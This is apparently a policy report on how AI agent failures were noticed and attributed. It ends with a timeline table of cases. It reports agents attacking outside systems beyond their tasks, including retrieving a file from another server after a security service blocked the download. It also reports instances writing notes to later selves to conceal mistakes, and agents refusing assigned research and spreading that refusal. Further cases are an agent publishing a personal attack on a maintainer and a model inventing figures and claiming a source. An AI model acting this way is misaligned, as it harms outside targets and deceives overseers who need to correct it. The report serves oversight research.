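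Anthropic examined a similar question about the PyPI incident by rerunning Mythos 5 from particular points in the transcript and changing the evidence it saw. Making it clearer that the environment was real did not meaningfully change the model's behavior, but the model stopped when the evidence was unambiguous. A deployer therefore cannot rely on hints that a target is real to restrain a model like this one.

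In Anthropic's simulation of the incident, the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took harmful actions only after correctly stating that their environment was simulated. They might refrain from harming targets they recognise as real, but a simulation cannot establish that.

AISI has since looked for similar conduct in OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. In September it reported that the model carried out unsanctioned attacks of this kind in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models had. An officer at one company could have investigated an incident thoroughly without learning that another developer's model had the same tendency.

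### Traces in public records

Transluce, an independent research laboratory, found earlier agent activity without access to any developer's logs by studying records from urlquery, a public service that scans web pages. Lemieux and Abouzeid report three cases in these records, between 25 May and 21 June, in which agents probed public data providers for weaknesses. The agents had ordinary data-retrieval tasks and turned to probing when normal requests failed.

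The targets were a university's digital library, the website Data USA and the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. None of the attacks succeeded. In the Australian case, a security service blocked a download, but the agent then got the same public file from another of the agency's servers.

Transluce linked two of the cases to OpenAI's agents by their targets, tactics and timing. It found the same pattern of behaviour as early as 6 March, more than two months before the first note on OpenAI's package server. The evidence for the attribution is partly circumstantial, and the records do not prove that agents learned the behaviour from one training run to the next.

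Even so, an outside group had found signs from before OpenAI's own account begins. A central body could regularly search public records like these and compare agents from different developers. It would still miss agents whose traffic left no public trace, and it might need the developer's help to confirm who ran the agents it did find.

### Smaller cases from training and use

During the training of GPT-5.6 Sol, some instances of the model wrote instructions telling their later selves to conceal mistakes. Lemieux and Abouzeid report that a monitor covering 20 per cent of the samples caught the behaviour six weeks later. Sampling alone probably does not explain the delay. If the monitor had run throughout and recognised the behaviour in every sample it checked, it would have had about an 89 per cent chance of catching at least one of ten occurrences. Either the behaviour was rare at first,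 the monitor missed some of it, or the monitor started late.

In an internal Anthropic experiment, a Claude agent refused to invent new ways for models to misbehave, and other agents that shared its notebook then refused as well. The usual performance measures looked normal, so people had to notice that the agents were avoiding the work, which took three days. Whether the refusals were wrong is debatable, but the people running the experiment needed to know about them.

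The target of one agent in ordinary use was also the person best placed to notice the failure. Anthropic (2026) describes how an agent built with a tool called OpenClaw published a personal attack on a maintainer of matplotlib, a Python charting library, who had rejected its code. Lemieux and Abouzeid have low confidence that an autonomous agent was responsible. The anonymous operator came forward only later, and no developer's test log could have connected that operator to the post.

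### The failures missing from this record

These cases include only failures that someone noticed and disclosed. Anthropic's incidents were in its records for months before another company's announcement prompted a search. According to DHInsights, Meta disclosed in early August that one of its models had breached an outside company during a test. The cluster of announcements in July and August may therefore reflect more searching as well as more failures. A developer may have reported nothing because its models are safer or because it has not looked.

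The record is also heavily skewed towards developers and testers. Lemieux and Abouzeid coded 18 incidents and describe only one, the matplotlib case, as involving a deployed agent. They excluded incidents known only from press coverage and note that only AISI's case had a usable denominator, so their collection cannot show how common such failures are.

Testing conditions can make dangerous behaviour more likely. OpenAI's tests ran without its normal safeguards, and ExploitGym's 898 tasks included 198 that no model had solved. These unsolved tasks made up 93 per cent of those that agents discussed on the message board. In preliminary experiments after the incident, OpenAI found that the instructions and software it uses in its products could cut a model's tendency to attack systems outside the task more than 100-fold. A deployer with those safeguards should expect far fewer incidents of this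 kind.

Testing also makes failures easier to reconstruct. Developers had transcripts, security teams and the ability to rerun a model, while a housing office might have only the final answer an employee pasted into a letter. In May, an internal OpenAI model that could not get some county earnings data gave nine values and claimed to have copied them from a website's chart. If an ordinary employee had used those numbers in a report, the error might have looked like a human mistake, as the invented West Ham match first did.

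The testing incidents do not show how well a deployer's oversight officer would have done, because none happened at an organisation that only used the model in its everyday work. They do provide evidence about internal monitoring, and OpenAI's staff noticed a problem weeks before the harm but failed to act on it. The West Midlands case is the closest comparison from an ordinary deployer, so the table includes it alongside the main cases.

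| Case | First sign | First known to notice | First to attribute it to AI | Time from first sign to attribution | What stopped it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o flattery | April 2025, after an update | Users | Users | Almost none | OpenAI withdrew the update |
| West Midlands Police | October 2025, false match in a document | Outside critics, by 1 December | An MP raised the possibility on 1 December; the chief constable confirmed it on 12 January | 81 days to confirmation | Nothing before the panel's decision |
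| OpenAI agents on its own server | 12 May 2026, first note | An OpenAI team, in late May | The same team | About two weeks | OpenAI rebuilt the server in July, but agents returned |
| Intrusion into Hugging Face | 11 July 2026, break-in | Hugging Face's alert system | Hugging Face, by 16 July; both companies linked it to OpenAI on 20 July | Up to five days to identify an AI agent, nine to identify OpenAI | Hugging Face removed the intruder; OpenAI later ended the tests |
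| Anthropic's first three incidents | April 2026 for the earliest | PyPI's security system for one; Anthropic's review for the others | Anthropic, 23–24 July | About three months for the earliest | PyPI removed the package; one model stopped itself; nobody intervened in the other attack |
| Anthropic's fourth incident | January 2026 | Anthropic, in August | Anthropic | About seven months | No known intervention |
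| UK AISI test | 25 July 2026 | Probably someone outside AISI | AISI staff, 28 July | About three days | The maintainer refused the code; AISI ended the runs |
| Probes of public data providers | 6 March 2026 | Transluce | Transluce | More than four months | The attempted attacks failed |
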